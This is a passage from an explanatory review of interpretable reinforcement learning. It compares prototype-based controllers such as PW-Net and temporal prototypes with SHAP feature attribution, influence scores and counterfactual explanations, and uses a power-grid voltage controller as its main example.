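After 200 rounds of training, the procedure compares the recorded states with a slowly updated copy of each proxy, which is more stable than the proxy itself. The state nearest to each copy becomes the prototype for that proxy's label. Selection takes about seven hours on one graphics processor, or two hours with parallel computation. The engineer then trains an ordinary PW-Net with these prototypes.

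For continuous commands, Vamshi and Yang take absolute values before finding the dominant one, which discards direction. They avoid this in the driving task by treating left and right as separate labels. The voltage problem would need a similar split. Without it, moments when customer 7 had to cut generation would share a label with moments when it had to export more, and one prototype would have to represent opposite commands.

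The table gives their average rewards on CarRacing, the driving task, on the video game Pong, and on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot.

| | CarRacing | Pong | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 219.56 ± 0.85 | 12.07 ± 0.39 | 312.32 ± 0.21 |
| Vamshi and Yang's selection | 220.91 ± 0.85 | 14.96 ± 0.45 | 312.10 ± 0.17 |
| PW-Net | 220.72 ± 0.34 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 308.27 ± 3.41 |
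| Jointly learned prototypes | −10.23 ± 2.20 | 8.64 ± 1.27 | 197.85 ± 52.19 |
| k-means clustering | −1.56 ± 0.81 | −19.47 ± 2.49 | −105.68 ± 0.54 |

The first three rows are nearly equal on CarRacing. Vamshi and Yang describe a controlled comparison with identical training and random seeds, but say they took PW-Net's CarRacing and Pong scores from Kenny, Tucker and Shah's paper because they couldn't reproduce the human choice of prototypes. They reran only the original controller. A lead of 0.19 between scores from different experiments doesn't show that either method is better. On HumanoidStandup, automatic selection scored 75,113 and the original controller 74,931, with a reported uncertainty of more than 800 on each. The results do suggest that automatic selection loses little or no reward on these tasks, which is useful where nobody can pick prototypes by eye.

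The Pong results are odder, because a perfect imitation would score the same as the original controller, but one wrapper scored almost three points more and the other more than one point less. Vamshi and Yang suggest that prototypes can help a wrapper generalize better than the controller it learned from. They don't test this explanation or report how often the wrapper's moves match the original's. Borzillo and colleagues found that PW-Net chose the original controller's move in Pong 88.93% of the time. A higher score is useful to someone who plans to deploy the wrapper, but it is also a sign that the wrapper plays differently from the original controller, which is a problem for someone who wants to explain the original.

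Other experiments contradict the impression from the bottom two rows that joint learning and clustering perform poorly. Borzillo and colleagues built a jointly trained version of PW-Net, with a single shared projection and trainable weights. It scored 112.05 on CarRacing, where Vamshi and Yang's baseline of the same name scored −10.23. That is still only about half the 218.57 that PW-Net scored in Borzillo and colleagues' tests.

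The paper's main proposal, Shared-PW-Net, learns its prototypes jointly and closes the gap, with a reward of 219.35. It holds a common pool of prototypes and gives each action a few slots. Training gradually assigns each slot a single prototype, with a penalty for giving two slots of the same action the same one. Different actions can share a prototype, and in one trained version the same left-hand scene served both steering and accelerating. After the first ten rounds, training replaces every prototype with the nearest recorded case every two rounds, which gives the rest of the wrapper time to adapt to the replacements.

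The prototypes' starting values also affect performance. For each action, Borzillo and colleagues use k-means to cluster the states in which the original controller performed that action more strongly than average, and start the prototypes from the cluster centres. With four prototypes, using this method instead of a random start raised the CarRacing reward from 211.48 to 219.20 and cut the mean squared action error from 4.14 to 0.78. With six prototypes, the random start did nearly as well. So k-means can supply good initial prototypes for training to improve.

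Shared-PW-Net earned practically the same reward as PW-Net on CarRacing, but its mean squared action error was 0.44, about seven times PW-Net's 0.06. There are evidently many ways to drive that track well, so a vendor who reports only the reward hasn't shown that the wrapper behaves like the controller it replaced.

Adding prototypes doesn't reliably improve the controller. In Vamshi and Yang's tests, more prototypes raised the BipedalWalker reward until it levelled off, but in Pong the reward rose and then fell. They attribute the drop to noise in the encoding of Pong's pixels, which accumulates as the number of comparisons grows. More prototypes also give an operator more to read.

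### A moment or a whole day

A PW-Net prototype is a single state, although in Pong that state includes several consecutive frames and so contains a little history. An operator who wants to know why the voltage controller has been cutting generation since eleven may learn more from a recorded day than from a single state. Dobravec and Žabkar therefore use time windows as prototypes, and choose them by finding recurring scenarios in the original controller's behaviour.

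They run the original controller, record its latent representation and action at every step, and cut the recordings into overlapping windows. A network compresses each window into one vector, and k-means groups the vectors into scenarios. For each scenario, the window nearest to the cluster centre, called the medoid, becomes a prototype, so each prototype is a recorded stretch of the controller's behaviour rather than an average.

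Dobravec and Žabkar compare windows by dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one sequence stretch or shrink in time to match another, so two sunny days count as alike even if one peaks an hour later. With this distance, they try between two and eight scenarios and keep the smallest number that clearly tightens the groups, stays stable when the clustering restarts from different random points, and gives scenarios that people can tell apart.

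The wrapper resembles PW-Net but uses one shared temporal encoder instead of the separate projections. At each step it encodes the latest window, computes its similarity to every prototype with the same logarithmic formula, and combines the similarities linearly into an action. The scenarios serve only to select the prototypes.

In CarRacing, each window is 100 steps long, enough for a bend or a straight, and the two scenarios that emerged were turning and driving straight. In the voltage problem, each window is 96 steps, or one day, and three scenarios emerged: quiet periods with voltages near nominal, ordinary variable days, and days when solar output pushes the voltages up. The network's operators recognized all three.

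Having so few prototypes limits what the wrapper can do. If each voltage scenario supplies one prototype, three similarities determine all seven commands, and every set of commands is a blend of three fixed patterns, apart from any final limiting. The wrapper can't adjust customer 3 alone unless some blend of those patterns does so. In CarRacing, the two illustrated prototypes are a left turn and a straight. The car may still get through a right-hand bend, but neither prototype is an example of one that could explain how it steered.

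Dobravec and Žabkar measure fidelity in CarRacing by the action error. The squared error, summed over a window of 100 steps and three action components, was 2.418. Dividing by 300 gives a mean squared error of 0.00806 per step and component. Its square root is about 0.09, which is 4.5% of the steering range and 9% of each pedal's range. They report no CarRacing reward, so these figures don't show how well the wrapper drives.

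The reported rewards come from 20 simulated episodes of the voltage problem. They are easy to mistake for CarRacing scores because both are near 220.

| Voltage control | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 221.80 | 12.60 | 201.00 |
| PW-Net | 220.67 | 17.89 | 185.80 |
| Temporal prototypes | 211.47 | 14.60 | 168.40 |

PW-Net lost less than 1% of the original controller's reward, while the temporal wrapper lost 5%. If the episodes are independent, the 10-point gap between the temporal wrapper and the original is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap between the two wrappers is less certain, at about 1.8 times its standard error. In a safety-critical setting, the worst episode matters more than the mean, and the temporal wrapper's worst was more than 30 points below the original controller's. Dobravec and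 Žabkar say the number and size of voltage violations were close to the original's, but they give no figures.

It isn't surprising that windows failed to improve the imitation. The original controller reads only the present voltages, so the latest latent representation is enough for a wrapper to copy its command. The other 95 steps add information that the original never used. An explanation such as "today so far resembles this recorded day" can therefore be true of the wrapper's calculation but not of the original controller's.

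Until a full window of readings exists, Dobravec and Žabkar fill the missing steps at the beginning with padding. Each episode and each window lasts one day, so at one in the afternoon the window holds 53 readings and 43 padded steps. The wrapper has to match this partly padded window against complete days. An operator would want to know whether matches made in the morning are as reliable as those made in the evening, which an average over whole episodes doesn't show.

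### Wrapping a trained controller or training a new one

All the designs so far copy an existing controller. The alternative is to put prototypes into the controller before it learns the task. *This State Looks Like That*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, does this with ProtoSAC, which builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous commands. In SAC, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward they will lead to.

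ProtoSAC replaces the usual actor with one made of prototypes. Each prototype stands for a cluster of similar states and has its own Gaussian distribution of actions, with a typical action and a spread around it. In a new state, the actor combines these distributions, weighting each by how similar the state is to its prototype. In PW-Net, an engineer decides in advance that the left-turn prototype pushes the steering left, whereas ProtoSAC learns from reward what each prototype should recommend.

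The paper tests ProtoSAC on eight continuous-control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module, and claims that it matches ordinary SAC on reward and gives more transparent and faithful explanations. These tasks are small, so the result is weak evidence that ProtoSAC would match SAC at controlling a power network or driving a car in traffic. But it is evidence against the view that prototype-based controllers work only as copies of a stronger controller.

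The idea is older than ProtoSAC. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning From A Mixture Of Interpretable Experts* describes a controller made of simple experts, each of which recommends an action based on the distance to a prototypical state. These states come from recorded trajectories so that people can inspect them. This makes them hard to learn by gradient-based training, which improves a network through many tiny adjustments, because no tiny adjustment turns one recorded state into another. The wrappers avoid this difficulty by picking cases beforehand, or by letting the prototypes move freely and returning them to real cases from time to time.

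That design keeps a complex network for predicting value during learning and makes only the policy readable. This is reasonable, since the policy chooses the action. However, a report on related work by Akrour, Tateo and Peters, published by the German high-performance computing centre HKHLR, concludes that interpretable policies often require more complicated algorithms and more computing power.

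Training from the start leaves no original controller for the explanation to misrepresent, and the encoder can develop alongside the prototypes. But an engineer who already has a tested controller would have to repeat the trial and error of reinforcement learning. A wrapper reuses the existing controller, and PW-Net's second stage takes only ten rounds of training in Vamshi and Yang's experiments. As a compromise for future work, they propose adding a mild penalty to the original controller's training to make its latent representation easier to explain with prototypes.

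Kenny (2024) describes CW-Net, a wrapper that explains the motion planner of a real self-driving car using concepts that people understand rather than exemplars, and contrasts it with earlier work on toy problems and in simulation, including PW-Net. According to MIT News, the research appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. CW-Net makes it more plausible that a wrapper can work outside a simulator, but it doesn't show that recorded cases would help a driver.

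### The argument for building interpretability in

Cynthia Rudin, one of the creators of the image classifier ProtoPNet, made the best-known case for interpretability by design in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that always agreed with the model could replace it, and that users generally can't tell where it is wrong. She also disputes the assumption that an interpretable model has to perform worse.

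The Pong figures illustrate her first point. If PW-Net is used to explain the original controller's moves, about one explanation in nine is for a different move. Using PW-Net to choose the moves removes this error. On her second point, the best wrappers match the original controller's reward on simple tasks, but the temporal wrapper earned about 5% less on a harder one.

Her argument only partly supports PW-Net, because the encoder and the projections are still neural networks that people can't interpret. A critic could fairly call PW-Net an opaque model with a transparent last layer. A defender could reply that a supervisor can at least object when a match looks absurd. Experiments are needed to test how well people do this and whether a plausible match can mislead them.

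The first drawback of building the controller this way is the work of curation. If the prototypes are picked by hand, someone who knows the task has to choose them and set a weight for each combination of prototype and output. This gives each prototype a known meaning, but the work grows quickly with the number of commands. Automatic selection saves most of this effort, but someone still has to check that the selected prototypes make sense to readers, because a recorded state made of joint angles and speeds may be an excellent prototype for the wrapper but useless to a reader.

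Rare events are a more serious problem. Dobravec and Žabkar check that each prototype lies close to its 25 nearest windows, which confirms that it represents common behaviour but also excludes rare events such as a cable failure. They acknowledge that their method doesn't select rare but critical states, and they suggest adding such cases explicitly or relying on other safeguards. One such safeguard is to require human approval when all similarities are low, but this needs a threshold, and the wrapper must show the similarities themselves. If the display shows only each prototype's share of the total similarity, the closest prototype can look like a confident match for a cable failure even when the two have little in common.

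An engineer who adds the missing case by hand has to retrain the wrapper, because a new prototype adds a term to the sum. The training data come from the original controller, which may have encountered few cable failures or none. If it handled those failures badly, the wrapper would learn to recognize the emergency and repeat the controller's mistake.

Every wrapper depends on the original controller in this way. Dobravec and Žabkar assume that the original is already well trained and that the network's behaviour doesn't change. If the encoder has discarded some fact about the state, no projection can recover it. And if many more customers on the line install solar panels, a past sunny day is no longer a good guide to a new one. The engineer then has to retrain the original controller, select new prototypes and train the wrapper again before trusting the cases it cites as guides to what the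 network needs.

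## Why the two explanations answer different questions

When a controller decides by comparison with prototypes, the same command can have both an exemplar-based explanation and a feature attribution. A small example shows where they differ.

### One command explained both ways

The following controller is an illustration with invented numbers. It has two inputs, voltage and solar output, each either low (0) or high (1). It outputs a single score. If the score is positive, the controller curtails (cuts the customers' generation), and if the score is negative, it does the opposite. It stores two prototypes. Prototype A is a recorded day when voltage and solar output were both high, (1, 1), and has a weight of +1. Prototype B is a day when both were low, (0, 0), and has a weight of −1. The latent representation is the pair of inputs, and the controller uses PW-Net's logarithmic similarity with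 ε = 0.01.

Suppose both inputs are high. The squared distance is 0 to A and 2 to B, so

> A contributes +1 × log(1 / 0.01) = +4.605
>
> B contributes −1 × log(3 / 2.01) = −0.400
>
> score = 4.205

The controller curtails because the situation matches day A, with a slight pull the other way from day B.

Computing the attribution requires the score for every combination of inputs. If one input is high and the other low, the situation is equally far from both prototypes, so the prototypes' contributions cancel.

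| Score | Solar output low | Solar output high |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage low | −4.205 | 0 |
| Voltage high | 0 | 4.205 |

With (0, 0) as the baseline, revealing the voltage first raises the score from −4.205 to 0, and revealing it second raises the score from 0 to 4.205. The voltage's Shapley value is the average of these two rises, 4.205. The same calculation gives solar output the same value. The two values add up to 8.41, the full rise from −4.205 to 4.205. The prototypes' contributions add up to only 4.205 because they account for the score itself, not its change from the baseline.

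If we change only the baseline, to (0, 1), a sunny day with low voltage, the baseline score is 0. Solar output is already high in this baseline, so revealing it changes nothing and its attribution falls to 0, while the attribution for voltage stays at 4.205. The controller has not changed, and A and B contribute the same amounts as before.

The next comparison returns to the first baseline and changes only the cases. If two recorded days replace A, each with A's latent position and half its weight, each day contributes 2.303. The score stays the same for every possible input, so the Shapley values do too, whichever baseline the engineer uses.

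The attribution depends on the choice of baseline, which the prototype calculation never uses. How the controller stores its experience affects which cases are listed, but doesn't change the attribution as long as the outputs stay the same. Both explanations correctly describe the same function, so a mismatch between them isn't evidence that either is wrong.

These choices can mislead people. If the engineer splits A into twelve days instead of two, each contributes 0.384, which is less than the 0.400 that B subtracts. A screen that shows only the case with the largest contribution in either direction would then show B, a quiet day, even though the controller is curtailing. Grouping near-identical cases before ranking them avoids this.

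Feature attribution also requires the engineer to assume what the controller would do with missing information. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of their road-sign car. One version follows the arrow and picks a direction at random if it can't see it. The other can work out the turn from either the arrow or the distance. Both turn right at the first junction when the whole sign is visible. The arrow scores 0.5 for that turn and the distance scores 0 in the first version, while each scores 0.25 in the second.

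### Which inputs, and which situation

Feature attribution shows which inputs affected an action relative to a baseline, while an exemplar that the controller used shows which known situation the controller treated the current one as.

The difference matters most when something is wrong. Suppose the toy controller reads high voltage and low solar output, perhaps because a sensor has failed. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the voltage gets a Shapley value of 4.205, the same as on the sunny day, and solar output gets 0. These values tell an operator which reading to check, but not that the situation is unusual. The similarities show that it is unusual, because both prototypes have a similarity of only 0.683, against 4.605 for a perfect match. But an operator who sees only the similarities can't tell which reading is out of place.

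The two methods can also work together. In the original example, today's similarity to day A is 4.605, and it would be 0.400 at the baseline (0, 0). Applying attribution to that similarity instead of the score splits the difference equally, with about 2.10 for each input. The operator can then see which readings make today look like day A.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the controller's reasoning. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms, and give an example from Minesweeper. Unopened squares that hid mines had negative Shapley values for the agent's expected return. A natural guess was that seeing such a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. To support this guess, they had to compute separate attributions for the probability of opening each square.

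People who supervise a controller have other questions as well, and neither explanation can settle them alone.

| Question | Explanation that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Which inputs moved this action, relative to what? | Feature attribution with a stated baseline |
| Which known situation is this being treated as? | Exemplars that the controller used to decide |
| Which training experience caused the behaviour? | Attribution to training trajectories |
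| What would have changed the outcome? | Counterfactual action sequences |
| What happens next? | Simulated runs of the controller |
| Why this sequence of actions? | Ranking and summary of whole trajectories |

### Which training experience caused the behaviour

In the voltage study, Dobravec and Žabkar recorded their prototypes by running the original controller after its training had finished. A matched day is therefore an example of what the original controller had already learned, though an operator may mistake it for the experience that taught the controller what to do.

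Finding a cause requires going back to the training data. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta et al., 2023) does this for offline reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The paper presents its method as a complement to saliency maps. The ideal explanation would be the smallest set of trajectories whose absence from training would have changed the action. Finding it would take far too many retrainings, so the method works with groups of trajectories.

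Deshmukh and colleagues use a network to turn each trajectory into one vector, then group the vectors with a clustering algorithm. For the video game Seaquest and for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they first cut the trajectories into pieces of 30 and 25 steps respectively. The clusters correspond to recognizable behaviour, such as refilling oxygen or taking long strides. The researchers then retrain the controller once for each cluster, leaving that cluster out and keeping everything else the same. They trained 10 extra controllers for a small grid puzzle, 8 for Seaquest and 10 for HalfCheetah.

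To explain an action, the method computes what each retrained controller would do in the same state. The clusters whose removal changes the action most become candidates. It then picks the candidate whose removal changes the dataset as a whole the least and shows the three trajectories from that cluster that best fit the situation.

Removing a cluster to see whether the action changes comes closer to identifying a cause than finding a matched case does, because removal is an intervention. But if two clusters each contain enough evidence to teach the same action, removing either one alone changes nothing. When no removal changes the action, all clusters tie and the published procedure still selects one, so anyone who uses the method should check that the action changed.

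Deshmukh and colleagues also asked people to identify the trajectories behind an agent's moves on a simple grid. On average, participants wrongly attributed the factors behind a decision 30% of the time, and they missed important trajectories. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* treats this as a reason to compute such attributions rather than rely on intuition. However, a reproducibility study by Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) found partial support for the paper's other main claims but could not support the one based on the human study, so the 30% figure is weak evidence.

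For the voltage controller, the equivalent experiment would be to remove the days with strong sun from the two years of training measurements, retrain, and see whether the new controller still cuts generation at customer 7. However, the original controller learned online, by acting in the simulation, which complicates the experiment. An early experience changes the controller, which then visits different states, and those states become its next training data.

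Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, deal with this by explaining one round of training at a time. They study Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that also trained the voltage controller. In each round, PPO collects a batch of experience and then updates the controller on that batch. Each record in the batch contains a state, an action, a reward and an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better it was than the controller's average behaviour in that state. The influence of record i is

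> Iᵢ = sum over the updates that used record i of [ ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, record i) ]

Here θ denotes the controller's parameters, L is the objective that PPO maximizes, and f is the target of the explanation, which can be the log-probability of one action in one state or a stand-in for the expected return. The gradients of L and f are the directions in parameter space that increase each of them fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the record strengthened the behaviour.

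In one of their experiments, the records most similar to the situation being explained were not always the most influential. The experiment traced how a car in a highway simulation learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle. In the early rounds, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive estimated advantage or another action had a negative one, largely regardless of the surrounding traffic. Only later did the influential records come mostly from similar situations, with the car close behind another. Near the end of training, most influence scores fell close to zero and became noise.

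Unlike SHAP and prototypes, the scores can also be used to find training records worth removing. The records that most harmed learning tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign. Removing them improved training, which is some evidence that the scores track real effects. But a score covers only the round in which PPO used the record, not how the record changed the data collected afterwards. And because influence fades to noise as training converges, explaining a finished controller this way requires saved copies of the controller and its data from earlier rounds.

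Explanations that credit past experience also differ in how much of it they credit at once. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to short behavioural segments because a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours. A whole-day exemplar has the same problem, since the day includes a quiet morning, a midday peak and an evening of high demand, and an operator may not know which part is relevant.

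### What would have changed the outcome

After a bad day on the network, an engineer may want to know which commands should have been different. A feature attribution can't show this, because it concerns changes to the controller's inputs, not its commands. A matched day shows what happened under a similar sequence of commands, but the weather and customer demand also differed.

In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) start from a recorded sequence of states and actions and look for an alternative sequence that changes at most k actions and would have led to the best outcome. The limit keeps the alternative close to what really happened, so that a person can learn from it.

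The search works backwards from the last step. Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected reward over the final r steps, starting in state s with c changes still allowed. At each step there are two options, and h is the larger of their values:

> keep the recorded action a: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c)
>
> switch to the best other action a′: R(s, a′) + Σ P(s′ | s, a′) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

R is the immediate reward, and each sum runs over the possible next states s′. Switching to a different action uses one of the allowed changes, and when none remain, only the recorded action is available. The method doesn't have to try every possible sequence, and its computation grows in proportion to n²mTk for n states, m actions, T steps and k changes.

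The difficult part is P, the probability of reaching state s′ on that particular occasion, given what actually happened, rather than the usual probability of reaching it. Tsirtsis and colleagues model each transition by adding a random number to the log-probability of every possible next state, and the state with the highest total becomes the next state. The recorded outcome rules out many of the random numbers that could have been drawn, so the method samples sets of numbers that fit the record and reuses them with the changed action. As a result, the recorded outcome can change to another only if the new circumstances make the other outcome more likely, relative to the recorded one, than it was before.

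They applied this to cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, using records from 73 patients who attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five severity levels, and the action was one of 11 session themes. For most patients, changing up to three sessions would have improved the expected outcome only modestly, but for 20% of patients the improvement exceeded 3%. For one patient it was 9.5%, and the suggested changes fell most often at three points in the therapy, the first when the patient had begun to get worse after an earlier improvement. The method recommended replacing some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on behavioural activation. A clinical psychologist involved in the original trial considered this sensible, because restructuring is very hard for patients with severe symptoms.

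These figures depend on the assumed model of chance, and other models that fit the same data could produce different figures. Tsirtsis and colleagues say the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the choice of model. They did not test whether therapists would benefit from seeing the explanations.

A voltage engineer would be in a better position because Dobravec and Žabkar's simulation takes each day's solar output and demand from measurements. The engineer can replay the same day with a few different commands, without guessing the weather. The replay assumes that customers would have used the same power regardless of the commands, and that the simulation matches the real network. Tsirtsis and colleagues' search algorithm would need changes, because it works only with a small number of discrete states and actions, while the voltage controller has continuous readings and seven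 continuous commands.

A counterfactual sequence explains the outcome, not the controller. The search that produces it doesn't use the controller's internals, and it may return a command that the controller would never issue. To learn why the controller didn't issue that command, the engineer has to use an attribution or a matched case.

### What happens next, and why this sequence

The controller matches today to a recorded day by comparing windows, and this calculation doesn't predict that today will continue like the recorded day. The recorded afternoon and evening are therefore not a forecast, though they are easy to read as one. A prediction attribution doesn't show what the controller will do either, only which readings an estimate of future reward depends on.

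The direct way to find out is to run the controller forward in a simulation, using a weather forecast in place of the day's measurements. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* that even well-chosen recordings of ordinary behaviour reveal little about how an agent acts in unfamiliar conditions. Their method steers the agent into a wider range of unseen states and shows what it does from there. In a user study with two tasks, both about checking whether an agent would perform well, people scored better with this method than with the baselines on one task. The result is mixed, but it concerns unfamiliar situations, which prototypes drawn from common behaviour leave out.

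The voltage controller issues 96 commands one at a time, under a policy trained to earn reward over the whole day. It never chooses a whole sequence, so the question of why it chose one is harder to define. We can still ask why this sequence was better than the alternatives, and at which moments the choice of command mattered.

*Know your Trajectory* (2025) scores each state's importance by combining the action's advantage in estimated return with the state's affinity to the goal, then uses these scores to rank whole trajectories. This works well on a mixture of good and poor trajectories from an agent that is still learning. With a fully trained agent, nearly all trajectories are of similar quality, so the ranking offers less insight. The voltage controller is fully trained, so ranking its days would probably not help much. *Know your Trajectory* suggests looking instead for the few critical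 states within a single trajectory.

An earlier method, HIGHLIGHTS, does something similar. According to *TREX* (2026), it finds the important states in an agent's run and shows each one with the states and actions around it. On the voltage network, its summary might show the hour before the batteries filled up and the hour when the controller began to curtail. *TREX* develops trajectory explanations for agents with several objectives. This is relevant to the voltage problem because the reward balances voltage quality against intervention and losses, so a sequence that looks odd on one of these measures may make sense on another.

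### Ninety-six maps or one day

Attribution and exemplars differ most visibly over time. A SHAP analysis of one day produces 96 separate sets of scores for a single customer's command, and 672 for all seven customers. An operator has to work out which changes between sets matter.

A temporal prototype can reduce this to one matched day for two reasons. Consecutive windows share 95 of their 96 steps, so the similarities usually change slowly. All seven commands also depend on the same few similarities, for every customer.

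"One matched day" is a simplification, because the wrapper recalculates its similarities every 15 minutes and the best match can change during the day. If the screen shows only the name of the best match, and that name is the same at 13:00 and 13:15, the operator can't tell why the command changed in between. The similarities must have changed, so the screen would have to show them too. Comparing the attributions at 13:00 and 13:15 would show which voltage accounted for the change.

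Step-by-step attributions can also reveal a pattern that a single case would not show, provided the sequence is short. Beechey and colleagues explain three successive guesses in a tiny version of Mastermind. At the first guess, the empty row where it will go gets most of the credit for the agent's choice. At the second, the credit moves to the clue showing how many letters are in the right place, and at the third, to the previous guess and its clues. A reader can easily compare three such maps and see how the agent uses new information as it arrives, but few operators would want to compare 96.

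*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) presents TRACE, a system that logs a robot's evidence, options and reasons at each decision, and compares it with SHAP and with LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. On a measure called temporal continuity, TRACE scores 99.0% over 500 simulated decisions, and SHAP and LIME both score 0%. But Temel did not run SHAP or LIME, and estimated their scores from what the methods are designed to do. The formula for temporal continuity also measures only how much time passes without a recorded decision, so if an engineer ran SHAP at every step and saved the results with each command, the score would be 100%. That complete log would not necessarily be a connected explanation, but the 0% doesn't show that attribution over time is impossible.

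### What attribution can recover

Someone who prefers attribution could reasonably object that an engineer doesn't have to read the scores one step at a time. The engineer can combine them over many steps, or compute them for the return instead of the command.

Combining the maps from different steps works if the engineer chooses the steps carefully. With conditional averaging, the signed scores for behaviour cancel to zero over the controller's whole run, but they need not cancel over a chosen part of it. An engineer could average the scores over sunny middays to learn which voltages typically push the command for customer 7 above its overall average at those times. This replaces dozens of maps with one and keeps the direction of each effect. However, it loses the order of events, so the average would not show that a reading matters only after the batteries have filled.

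Attributing the return instead of a single command captures some of the command's later consequences. Suppose that knowing the voltage at the last bus leads the controller to save battery capacity at eleven o'clock, and that this prevents a violation at one o'clock. An attribution for the eleven o'clock command shows only that the reading changed the command, while an outcome attribution also counts the benefit two hours later. However, an outcome attribution hides the reading only in the state being explained, so the controller may correct a poor command at its next step. A low score can therefore mean either that the reading was unimportant or that the controller had time to recover.

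An engineer could also treat the day's 96 commands as the inputs and the day's total reward as the output. Leaving out a command would mean not intervening at that step, and the engineer would simulate each combination to get its reward. The Shapley values would then show how much each command contributed to the day's reward, which is close to the question that counterfactual action sequences address. The engineer would have to sample the combinations because there are 2⁹⁶ of them.

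None of these extensions identifies a known situation. To find one using attributions, the engineer would have to compare today's pattern of scores with those from earlier days and show the closest match. That explanation would be case-based but still post-hoc, because the controller made no such comparison when it acted.

Every attribution needs a baseline, however, and a recorded case can supply one that people understand. In the toy example, the baseline (0, 0) happens to be prototype B, so the Shapley values of 4.205 and 4.205 account for the whole difference between the controller's current score and its score on that quiet day. An operator who wants to know what the values are relative to can look at the recording of day B instead of an average reading that may never have occurred.

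## Designing a comparison that is fair to both

The usual way to compare the two approaches is to give one group of people a prototype controller and its exemplars, and another group the original controller and its SHAP scores. If the exemplar group predicts the controller's actions better, five differences between the groups could explain the result:

- The controllers differ. A wrapper that blends a few prototypes may be easier to predict than the original network, even without an explanation.
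- The timing differs. The prototype controller used its exemplars to choose the action, while a separate procedure computed the SHAP scores afterwards.
- The form differs, since one group reads cases and the other reads scores.
- The amount of information differs. A recorded day on the voltage network includes 672 past commands, so the exemplar group also learns how the controller behaved on another occasion. The SHAP group gets one number per input.
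- Only one side may have had human curation. Someone may have picked the prototypes for their obvious meaning, while the SHAP scores came straight from the software's default settings.

An experimenter who wants to credit the use of cases has to rule out the other four.

### A comparison by properties

Dobravec and Žabkar criticize attribution but did not run it, comparing it with their own method only in a table of properties. The table lists whether saliency and attribution, concept-based explanations, PW-Net, scenario summaries and their own method are each pre-hoc, temporal, case-based, and able to describe global regimes (the recurring kinds of situation the controller meets).

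Dobravec and Žabkar designed their method to have these four properties, so it should be expected to come out ahead. Post-hoc feature attribution fails two of the columns by definition, because it can't be pre-hoc or case-based, however useful it is. An advocate of attribution could choose four other columns that the temporal wrapper would fail: gives a signed contribution for each sensor, states a baseline, works on a finished controller without further training, and doesn't reduce reward. Neither table would show whether an operator understands the controller better.

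Dobravec and Žabkar acknowledge that no measure of explanation quality is universally accepted. They instead measure fidelity, how well the scenarios cover and divide the controller's behaviour, and how close each prototype is to other recorded windows. An attribution has no scenarios or prototypes, so only fidelity could apply to both approaches. Attribution would automatically score higher on fidelity, because it leaves the original controller in charge and keeps all of its reward, while the temporal wrapper keeps 95%. Experts at Elektro Gorenjska confirmed that the exemplar-based explanations matched their intuition, but Dobravec and Žabkar don't report showing the experts SHAP scores for the same commands.

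### One question and one controller

The right design depends on what the experimenter wants to know. A grid company choosing between two products needs to know which complete package works better. *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022) describes a human study with this aim, which compared an interpretable classifier with opaque ones explained post hoc by LIME or SHAP. The usual comparison suits this purpose if both packages get equal effort and the results include any loss of reward. But it can't show that the exemplars caused the difference, so a researcher who wants to claim that needs a different design.

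Both explanations should also have the same target. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. A summary of three typical days explains the policy, while SHAP scores for customer 7's command at 13:00 explain one action. If the test is about single actions, the summary is at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to its use of cases.

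An experimenter can compare PW-Net with SHAP, even though one is a controller and the other a procedure, because participants see a display in both cases and both displays can be tested in the same way. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) points out that even a linear model or a decision tree needs some explanation to connect its internal state with a user's understanding. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) recommends that an evaluation depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether the explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account of it.

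Once the question is fixed, the most important change is to run SHAP on the prototype controller. This is possible because PW-Net, like any other function SHAP can explain, takes an input (a state) and returns an output (commands). Both groups then watch the same controller issue the same command. The two explanations should also cover the same output. In the earlier driving example, the prototypes' contributions added up to 1.39, which tanh turned into a steering command of 0.88. SHAP should explain the 1.39 rather than the 0.88, so that both groups read contributions on the same scale.

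Published studies don't always hold the controller or model fixed. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared several explanations of classifiers, but its prototype method was a separate model, so the results for that method may partly reflect how easy that model was to predict. For controllers, *xSRL* (2024) comes closer to holding the model fixed, because it tests local explanations, global explanations and a combination of the two on the same three agents. Using several controllers also guards against a result that depends on one lucky training run.

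### Separating timing from form

Comparing the prototype controller's exemplars with SHAP attributions for the same controller still varies both timing (pre-hoc or post-hoc) and form (exemplars or features). To separate the two effects, the experimenter also needs exemplars that the controller didn't use to choose its actions and a feature explanation that it did use.

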